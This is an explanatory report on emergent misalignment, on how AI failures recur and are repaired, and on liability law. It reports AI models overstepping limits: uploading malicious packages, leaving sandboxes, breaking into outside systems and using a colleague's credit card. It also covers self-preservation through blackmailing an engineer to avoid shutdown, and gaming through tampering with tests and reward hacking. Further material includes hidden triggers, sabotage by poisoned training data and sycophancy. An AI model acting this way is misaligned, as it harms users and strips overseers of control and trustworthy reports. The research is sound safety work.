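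Many researchers think that a character, or persona, connects training on insecure code to advice about violence, a link that neither the surprise nor the malice explains by itself. Pretraining exposes a model to all kinds of writers and fictional characters, and later training makes it write as a helpful assistant. A helpful assistant would hardly ever slip security flaws into its users' programs, but a malicious character might. Shifting toward that character therefore makes the model more likely to produce the training answers, and it also makes the model take on the character's other bad habits.

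The best evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after GPT-4o was trained on bad answers. They then turned each one up or down to see whether the model's behavior changed, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

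One of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. This is much stronger evidence of a causal role than a correlation would be. The researchers could also sometimes detect misalignment from the feature before the ordinary test questions revealed it.

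The same team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. The model received only scores, so it had no malicious text to copy, yet it still became broadly misaligned. Its chain of thought sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". The researchers conclude that training may be activating something already in the model.

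"Persona" describes a pattern in the model's behavior and activity, and doesn't require the model to have any view of itself. Researchers named the feature based on their interpretation of the texts that activate it, and those texts show a type of speaker more than a particular aim.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the model simply becomes an evil character. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. Questions closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. Before fine-tuning, there was almost no correlation.

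That correlation is somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 neighboring questions and reported the best-performing layer of each model. But they also tested the persona explanation more directly, by telling ordinary models to be evil. An evil character should be about as evil on any topic, and on average these models showed almost no link with distance. However, the four models differed widely. In Olmo, the instruction produced practically the same pattern as fine-tuning (−0.66 and −0.65), and in another model it produced the opposite pattern.

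Their experiment with format is stronger evidence against any account based on intent alone. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Training on the code version produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment than training on the advice version. The educational control varied the intent behind the same code, whereas this experiment presumably kept the intent the same, so a developer who looked only at intent would miss the difference.

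Li and colleagues also found signs that different kinds of bad data change a model in different ways. They took the internal "misalignment direction" of a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. The copy's share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced the share to 1.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one toxic persona is behind every case, but OpenAI studied its own models and Li's team used open ones, so both findings may be correct.

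Dubiński and colleagues favor a compromise interpretation, in which a model can learn a bad persona for some contexts and keep its normal one in others. This explains why the insecure-code model misbehaved more often when questions resembled coding tasks.

### Harmless data and subtle errors

Harmless training data can also cause this kind of spread, which suggests that implied malice isn't necessary. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

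Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a related effect with politics. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics, written from either a right-leaning or left-leaning viewpoint. The model's answers then moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even food and vacations. Its answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

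When the researchers asked eight open questions about what the model thought of various groups of people, 28% of the right-leaning economics model's answers were extreme. A model trained on 100 chats about music, written in the voice of a conservative country-music fan, gave extreme answers 51% of the time. The original model gave none. When the researchers put a few of the training examples into the original model's prompt instead of training it on them, its answers shifted in the same direction, but much less. Developers could use this method to quickly preview what a dataset will do.

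Neither harm nor malicious intent in the data would have predicted these results. The persona explanation fits them better, because a taste or an opinion suggests what kind of person holds it. If so, developers should ask who would typically write a set of training answers, and treat malice as only one possible warning sign.

Tan and colleagues suggest another reading, that even the unpopular tastes data implied malice to the model, because the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also reduced the misalignment from that data. This is possible, but it makes the claim about intent very hard to refute. If any data that causes misalignment must have implied malice to the model, implied malice can't be used to predict misalignment. To test the claim properly, researchers would need people or models to rate the intent behind each dataset before training.

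Wang and colleagues' comparison of subtle and obvious errors has the same problem. They generated wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Some were obviously wrong, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while others hid the error among technical details. Both kinds produced broad misalignment, and the subtle errors produced slightly more.

The result supports intent as a predictor if a hidden error looks more deceptive than an absurd one, which could be taken as a joke, but it counts against intent if a subtle error looks more like an honest mistake. The difference was small, and the grading may explain part of it, because the researchers treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those.

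Data from real work may also affect models differently from these artificial datasets. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned. Reward hacking on real coding tasks made models more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

### How reliable are the rates?

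Most studies use a short list of questions and let a language model grade the answers, so small differences between their results mean little. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a grading model that gave more than four fifths of the answers a score of either 20 or 30, and the threshold for misalignment was 30. A tiny change in how the grader scores answers could therefore change the reported rate substantially.

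The measured size of the effect also depends on the grader. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared two graders on the same 100 answers from models trained on insecure and secure code. Both graders' scores showed a gap in the same direction, but it was 1.04 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini. Graders can also miss failures entirely. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of bad examples placed in a model's prompt, had an independent rater check 80 answers, some chosen because they were borderline. The rater confirmed all 14 failures that the grading model had flagged and found 20 more.

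A single rate of misbehavior can also hide which kinds have spread. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate often had very different rates of the individual behaviors. They also cite Wang and colleagues' observation that insecure code tends to lead to control-seeking and violations of privacy, whereas bad advice leads to directly harmful recommendations. A company that deploys a model would want to know which of these to expect, and the label "malicious" is too general to predict that.

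The difference between the insecure-code model and its educational control, about 20% versus almost zero, is too large to attribute to the grader. Weaker findings, such as the slight advantage of subtle errors, could easily disappear with a different grader or set of questions.

### Repairs that leave triggers behind

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to repair at first. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on benign examples. About 200 examples completely suppressed the misalignment on their test, and in their experiments benign data could help even when it was unrelated to alignment.

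Dubiński and colleagues used a much larger amount of benign data and still found some misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when instructed to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. They call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data.

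The two results are compatible, since OpenAI's figure comes from ordinary questions. The remaining misbehavior is also rare, at about one answer in 250, and nearly all of it came from two of the eight questions. This might not matter for a chatbot with few users, but it is a bigger problem for a coding assistant, because it gets coding prompts all day.

Mixing benign data in with the bad left a much larger problem than adding it afterward. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o seemed fine on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instruction. The triggers don't have to involve code. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, the model behaved well when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

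Inoculation can leave triggers too, and some are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues repeated Tan's experiment with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The resulting models misbehaved under harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". These instructions did not have that effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another test, the researchers trained a model on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 answers used an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when a question asked for that format. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly always prevented this when there was no system prompt. But when that instruction was the system prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected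 characters" often brought the persona back. A different inoculation worked much better, and only prompts that closely resembled it still triggered the persona.

Anthropic's results may be better because it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers, usually after reasoning about them. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions while training models to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1%. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, rather than inoculation, eliminated misalignment in chats but left up to 70% of it on some tasks where the model acted as an agent.

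A benign explanation in the training data makes misbehavior less likely in ordinary use, but the model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles that data. Developers who know what was in the data can include such prompts in their tests, but anyone else would have to guess them.

Removing bad examples works better than inoculation when developers can identify them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained models on arithmetic puzzles that they could pass either by finding the answer or by tampering with the test. Inoculation kept cheating below 20%, but the model also solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. When the researchers deleted the cheating examples beforehand, cheating stayed near zero and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried. They needed to know which answers were wrong,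 but not why anyone had produced them.

### Implied intent and actual intent

The intent in these studies belongs to a character suggested by the training examples, and it can differ completely from what the developer wants. Betley and colleagues trained both the malicious-looking model and the educational one for the same purpose, to find out what would happen.

Suppose the tutorial authors in the retailer's case write that they are skipping the login step to keep the example short. Their tutorials then resemble the educational data. If someone removes the explanations before training and keeps only the requests and the code, the examples look more like an assistant betraying its users. The model might then learn something worse, even though the authors' intentions haven't changed.

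A saboteur could exploit this. An engineer who wants the assistant to leak customer records wouldn't want it to praise violence as well, because someone would notice. The engineer could keep the flaw narrow by presenting the doctored examples as class exercises or by inoculating them. Good behavior on unrelated questions therefore doesn't prove that the developer is honest.

Broad misbehavior doesn't prove sabotage either. In Khalifa and colleagues' main experiment, the team asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve the puzzles, and it sometimes tampered with the test when it couldn't find a solution. Nobody planted these cheating examples, which made up only 1.2% of the training data. After reinforcement learning, one model cheated on 96% of the puzzles, and its rate of cheating on a separate programming test rose from 3% to 38%. Similarly, if DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is a case of emergent misalignment,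 as CrowdStrike suggested, we can't infer from that what DeepSeek intended.

Implied intent also differs from a goal that a deployed model pursues. A model that says it would like to rule humanity has given a misaligned answer, but it may do nothing to make this happen. To find functional intent, researchers would need experiments like Gervais and Nay's, which put obstacles in an agent's way. Jose and Stastny came closer to this than most, with simulations in which a model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. But they measured how often the model did these things, not whether it would stop once it no longer needed to.

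## Whether intent predicts recurrence, and which repairs last

After the leak from the order page, the retailer and the assistant's developer both need to know how likely the same kind of failure is to recur in similar circumstances. Intent helps predict this if intended failures recur more often than others and investigators can tell which failures were intended. How much it helps depends on what other evidence they can get, and with an AI model they can often run the same request again.

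### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose half of all incidents come from something the model aims at and recur in 20% of similar situations, while the other half are slips and recur in only 1%. Both kinds do the same damage, so someone who looks only at the harm should expect the failure to recur in 10.5% of similar situations, the average of the two.

An expert now reads the records and labels each incident "intended" or "unintended", and is right 80% of the time about both kinds. The expected recurrence is then:

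- after the label "intended": 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%
- after the label "unintended": 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%

That difference is useful, but if the expert is right only 50% of the time, both figures are 10.5% and the label provides no information. An accuracy of 80% may be too high an estimate, given that Anthropic reversed its own account of the Mythos 5 incident within six weeks.

Suppose the investigators instead run the request ten times, and three of the runs fail. To compare the two causes, they divide the probability of this result under one by its probability under the other:

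(0.20 / 0.01)³ × (0.80 / 0.99)⁷ ≈ 8,000 × 0.225 ≈ 1,800

The reruns favor the frequent cause by about 1,800 to 1. The expert's label favors it by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1.

Investigators would be lucky to see three failures, because even the frequent cause produces that many in only about a third of such tests. A single failure favors the frequent cause by 3 to 1, which is weaker evidence than the label. Still, an investigator who blamed the frequent cause whenever any of the ten runs failed would be right about 90% of the time. With 50 reruns and a threshold of three failures, accuracy rises to about 99%. The label is therefore most useful when few reruns are possible, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the model or nobody kept the prompt.

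The example also assumes that intended failures recur more often. If a saboteur's flaw appears only for customers of one bank, while a habit learned from tutorials affects nearly everyone, the unintended failure is more likely to recur for most customers. Even a perfectly accurate label of intent would then lead to the wrong prediction for them.

Researchers could test whether intent or severity of harm better predicts recurrence by labeling many real incidents for both, rerunning each one, and comparing the labels with the results. None of the studies of the 2026 incidents does this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 698 incidents, but they know them only from posts on X, so nobody can rerun them. The claim that intent is the better predictor therefore rests on general arguments and a few closely studied cases.

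### How often the failures came back

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both built simulated versions of the summer's incidents and tested several models in them. In Anthropic's main version, a security exercise can be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, the company counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as inventing an identity, planting a doctored package or breaking into an outsider's system. It also tested whether models doing ordinary software work would try to break out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

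| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (the institute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | Not tested |

Mythos 5's conduct in July was clearly not a fluke, since it recurred in scenarios that two organizations had designed separately. But a model has no single recurrence rate, because the rate depends heavily on the kind of situation. Sonnet 4.6 was among the better models in the security exercise and the worst at staying in its sandbox. In the institute's original test, Mythos 5 acted against real people or organizations in 21% of runs, far below its rates in the simulations, partly because the simulations were harsher. Anthropic's automated auditor, a model that plays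 the outside world, tries to provoke bad behavior, and the institute's scenarios begin with a summary of failed attempts.

The figures of about 30% for the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, also need a caveat. Both took severely harmful actions only when they said their surroundings were simulated, and they were right. Anthropic can't tell whether they had recognized an unconvincing simulation or were looking for an excuse, as it thinks Mythos 5 was in July. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but explained away the people it met as bots or actors.

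The newer models' rates could also be too low, because the models may have recognized the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of the institute's runs, while later Claude models considered this much more often.

Anthropic also placed different models at the decisive moments of the real incidents and let each take one turn. When rerun from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading the malicious package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of runs and Opus 5 in all of them. But from the point where the internal research model had started attacking its target's neighbors, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 did in about 38% of runs. A developer that tested Opus 5 on only the first incident would have thought the problem was solved.

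### What a count can miss

Reruns measure how often a model fails under the conditions tested, but knowing what the model was trying to do may help predict how it will behave under other conditions. In the institute's scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code. However, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a model held back by obstacles could attack more often when attacking is easier.

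OpenAI's later and more capable models attacked more often (7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra). This supports the prediction only weakly, because both models usually cited scope or harm when they held back, and GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated.

Anthropic tested whether its coding product's automatic filter would have blocked the actions in the July incidents. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying a similar action, whereas Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. This fits the earlier diagnosis that Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed it had permission, because a denial corrects that mistake.

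Anthropic could have predicted this difference from a hypothesis about functional intent, but not from the two models' failure rates before the safeguard. It needed further reruns to confirm the hypothesis.

### Systematic and incoherent errors

Investigators can also ask how consistent a model's failures are, without deciding what it wants. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same models many times on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts:

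error = bias² + variance

Bias, in the statistical sense used here, measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, while variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

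Suppose the assistant leaves the login off the order page with probability p, and count a page with a login as 1 and a page without one as 0. The average answer is then p away from the right one, so bias² is p². The variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by that sum, which is 1 − p, so for a single request it gives no information beyond the failure rate.

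Error-incoherence becomes more informative across many requests. Suppose two assistants each leave out the login on 10% of pages. The first has a 10% chance of leaving it out on any request, while the second always leaves it out for a particular 10% of requests and never for the rest. Error-incoherence is 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second. If a customer whose page lacks a login makes the same request again, the first assistant will leave the login out 10% of the time and the second will leave it out every time.

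This relationship holds for any mixture of requests with yes-or-no outcomes. If we pick a failure at random and repeat the request, the chance of another failure is one minus the error-incoherence. We can therefore use consistency to predict recurrence without making any claim about intent. Consistency doesn't predict failure on a different request, because both assistants have the same 10% chance of failing on a new one from the same mixture.

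Consistency doesn't reveal intent either. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in a science quiz isn't pursuing anything, though Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. The assistant that learned from tutorials is just as consistent as the quiz model. A model with a purpose can also look incoherent if investigators measure its methods instead of its results. Mythos 5 tried one email provider after another in July, but all the attempts served the same plan.

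The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

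Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a bad goal.

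The replications of the Mythos 5 incident do not fit this conclusion well, because the tasks were long and difficult, yet the model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. One reason may be that the conclusion rests on tasks with clear right answers, for which the researchers believed training had rewarded roughly what developers wanted. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. A model that has learned to finish tasks by any means, and then receives one with no permitted solution, is closer to that situation. Another possible reason is that the models they tested date from 2025.

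The distinction helps developers choose a repair. When the researchers averaged several of a model's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. A developer could reduce slips by having the assistant write the order page several times and compare the versions. This works only before an irreversible action, because an agent that has deleted a customer's account can't average that action with others.

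### The search for a root cause

Fixing a systematic failure requires changing the model or its training. To learn what to change, Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It wrote 12 scenarios that tempt a model to explain away a rule or an inconvenient fact, ran each five times, and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

Mythos 5's biased reasoning score averaged about 4. Most earlier Claude models were slightly worse, at about 4.5 to 5.9, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2. Opus 4.6 was among the worst scorers, but it took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the replicated security exercises, about a quarter of Mythos 5's rate. This weakens the case for using biased reasoning to forecast harmful actions, though Mythos 5 may simply have been more capable of carrying out an attack.

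The company then searched its training records and found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of reinforcement learning episodes, most often when a model broke an instruction because the tests wouldn't check it. The rate didn't increase during training, so Anthropic thinks its training environments (the simulated tasks and their scoring) weren't directly rewarding the habit.

One group of tasks seemed a more likely cause of the biased reasoning. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In one, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic has fixed or removed many of these tasks. But late in training,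 Opus 5 made such excuses on this type of task slightly more often than Mythos 5 did, yet it turned out much less prone to biased reasoning. Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

Anthropic did find a gap in Mythos 5's training. During development, it had a few early environments in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of the model with them and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and tests showed only a small loss of alignment, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version and now considers the choice a mistake.

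In a later experiment, the company resumed training from a checkpoint, a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training, using a broader set of such environments. The average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The repair worked even though nobody had found the root cause or determined what Mythos 5 believed in July. The comparison covers only simulated scenarios, so it doesn't show how the retrained model would act on the real internet.

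There is also evidence for correcting training environments that reward cheating. Anthropic had trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, and tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This repair requires a developer to find which tasks can be passed by cheating, but not to know whether the model "wanted" to cheat. It also protects later models, which would otherwise learn the same habit from the same tasks.

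### Training on the case or on the reasons

When developers can't find a faulty environment, they can add examples of good behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. It addressed a failure from 2025, in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The models that resorted to blackmail often wrote that it was the best way to protect their goal, which looks like functional intent. The researchers, however, attribute the behavior to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. They think that when the model had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected a fictional AI to behave. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name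 other than Claude.

The researchers measured the average rate of misbehavior across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the amount of data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Examples added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Amount | Misbehavior afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma does the right thing | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
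| The AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

The AI behaved well in every example, so demonstrating the right action achieved little by itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their experiments support this but don't fully separate the effect of good reasons from that of well-written answers. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehavior was 19%, but the rewriting could have improved much besides the explanations.

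More importantly, although training on similar dilemmas lowered the measured rate, it didn't reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader audit. The model trained on advice did best in that audit, even though its training examples resembled the tests least. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Training on similar cases can therefore be worse than a partial repair, because it removes the warning sign without fixing the wider problem. Hidden triggers left by inoculation prompting create a similar danger.

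A repair also has to last through later training. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. In one experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mainly targeted harmful behavior, so the result doesn't show that the benefit would persist after months of rewards for finishing difficult tasks.

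Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5. That presumably includes Opus 4.7, which still attacked a real company in the July incidents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods prevent reward hacking, and they say they don't fully understand why some of them work. The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions suggests another limit, which is that a model may be able to give the right reasons without acting on them.

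The assistant's developer faces a similar choice. It could add thousands of order pages that require a login to the training data, but the assistant might then protect order pages and not appointment pages. Examples that explain why strangers shouldn't see customer records might carry over better to other pages, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test this on insecure code. The developer should test the retrained assistant on kinds of pages that were not in the training data.

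### When a repair entrenches the fault

In consistency training, developers train a model to give consistent answers. For example, they might have the model answer a question in several formats, then train it further on the answers that match. This is cheaper because it needs few or no human-written answers. It seems suited to fixing incoherent errors, though a model can also be consistently wrong.

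Suppose the assistant writes three versions of the order page and the developer keeps whatever the majority does about the login. If each version independently has a 20% chance of lacking a login, the majority will lack one 10.4% of the time, so the vote roughly halves the rate of missing logins. If each version has an 80% chance, the majority will lack one 89.6% of the time, and training on the winning pages would make the assistant more likely to omit the login.

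Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods of this kind. They made 108 faulty models by giving open models one of four faults, then applied the training. It generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, had little systematic effect on reliance on false patterns, and increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. With the most successful methods, reward hacking fell in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

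The researchers attribute their results to pressure to be consistent, which suppresses faults that disappear when the wording or format changes and can reinforce faults that stay stable. They also prove a more exact result for methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, such as the one the model is most confident in. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, choosing the top-scoring one increases misalignment, and choosing from more answers never lessens the effect. If they are less likely to be misaligned, the effect reverses. Developers could check which case applies on a sample before training.

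However, much of the reduction in unstable faults also occurred when the researchers trained models on their own answers without any selection, so selection doesn't explain most of the improvement. Selection and self-revision contributed more to the increase in sycophancy. The check on scores would therefore miss some of the changes this training causes.

The sycophantic models also show that the intent behind the data reveals little about the right repair. Africa and Mani trained them on mathematics conversations in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Although every example was honest, the habit was stable enough for consistency training to make it worse. The developer of the retailer's assistant should therefore find out how often the login is missing before trying consistency training. Training the assistant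 to agree with itself may help if only an occasional page lacks a login, but if most pages lack one, it could teach the assistant to leave the login out every time.

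## Liability law: compensation, punishment and discrimination claims

Retraining the assistant doesn't help the customers whose addresses have already leaked. They may want compensation, and a prosecutor may want to charge someone. Courts mostly award compensation without considering intent, but they do consider it when deciding on punishment. Some exceptions can leave victims with less money when the harm was deliberate.

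The table shows how an American court would probably treat each version of the leak. State laws differ, and courts have decided few cases about code written by AI.

| Type of case | An engineer doctored the training data | The assistant learned the habit from tutorials | The assistant made a one-off slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence claim against the retailer | Depends on whether it checked the page | Depends on whether it checked the page | Depends on whether it checked the page |
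| Negligence claim against the developer | Depends on its safeguards against insiders | Depends on whether it tested for missing logins | Weak, unless a cheap automatic check would have caught the slip |
| Intentional tort | Against the engineer | Against nobody, unless someone was practically certain of a leak | Against nobody |
| Punitive damages | From the engineer, and from the developer only if its managers were involved | From the developer, if its managers knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Unlikely |
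| Criminal charges | Against the engineer | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### Negligence

A person or company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and this causes harm. The retailer could have tested the page in a minute by opening it without logging in, so its customers have a fairly good case that it was careless, whatever the reason the check was missing.

The retailer also cannot defend itself by showing that many programmers would have missed the problem, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, an American appeals court held that tugboats should have carried working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs had none.

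The customers must also prove harm, and American courts disagree about whether a higher risk of identity theft counts as harm. A customer who has not yet suffered a loss may get no compensation, even if the leak was deliberate.

Intent matters more when customers sue the developer for what its engineer did. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, this doesn't cover an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer. The developer would be liable for an engineer who carelessly chose bad training examples, but perhaps not for one who was secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. If it isn't liable for the second engineer's acts, the customers would have to show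 that it supervised its staff badly, or try to collect from the engineer, who may have left the country.

Proof of intent can increase what a court awards, but it can also reduce what the victims receive because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended. California law bars insurers from covering a policyholder's willful acts.

Proof of a bad state of mind is more useful in the retailer's own claim against the developer. The developer's terms of service probably limit what it owes business customers. New York courts do not enforce such a limit if the company was grossly negligent or intentionally did wrong. An email in which an executive acknowledges the missing checks and orders the release anyway could greatly increase how much the retailer can recover.

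### Defective products

Product liability law is concerned with the condition of a product more than with anyone's state of mind. American law recognizes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
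- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such a risk.

The one-off slip and the engineer's planted flaw both resemble manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a single bottle, because the developer did not design its assistant to do either. The habit learned from tutorials is closer to a design defect, so the customers would have to show that the developer could reasonably have trained the assistant on better examples or added an automatic check for logins. Strangely, customers could therefore find it easier to win compensation for a slip that nobody could have prevented than for a habit that the developer could have found by testing.

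Courts may not accept the comparison with a cracked bottle, since every customer uses the same program and only its output varies. For a long time, they also treated software as information or a service, which strict product liability doesn't cover. Gervais and Nay think this is changing, and their main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product claims go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling's reasoning.

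Gervais and Nay argue that tort law can treat a deliberate design choice as a substitute for intent to injure. If a company designs a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot does this by exploiting lonely teenagers, the company intended the mechanism that caused the harm. This argument is weaker for the coding assistant, whose developer may have rewarded working pages but gains nothing from the missing login.

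Even a successful product liability claim may not cover much of the harm from the retailer's leak, because product liability is mainly for injuries and property damage, and a stolen address is neither. If somebody used the leaked membership list of a Uyghur community center to find and attack a member, the member's injuries would be the kind of harm product liability covers.

### Intentional torts, punitive damages and crime

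In tort law, someone intends a result if they want it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. That covers the engineer. It also covers a developer that wants only sales but is sure that customers' data will leak. It doesn't cover the executive who sees a serious risk and goes ahead without being substantially certain of harm.

That executive's company may have to pay punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter. In California, a claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes despicable conduct with conscious disregard for other people's safety or rights. A corporation is normally liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct, approved it, or knowingly employed a dangerous person. The developer could therefore owe punitive damages for a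 bias that its managers knew about and ignored, but not for sabotage by an engineer who deceived them.

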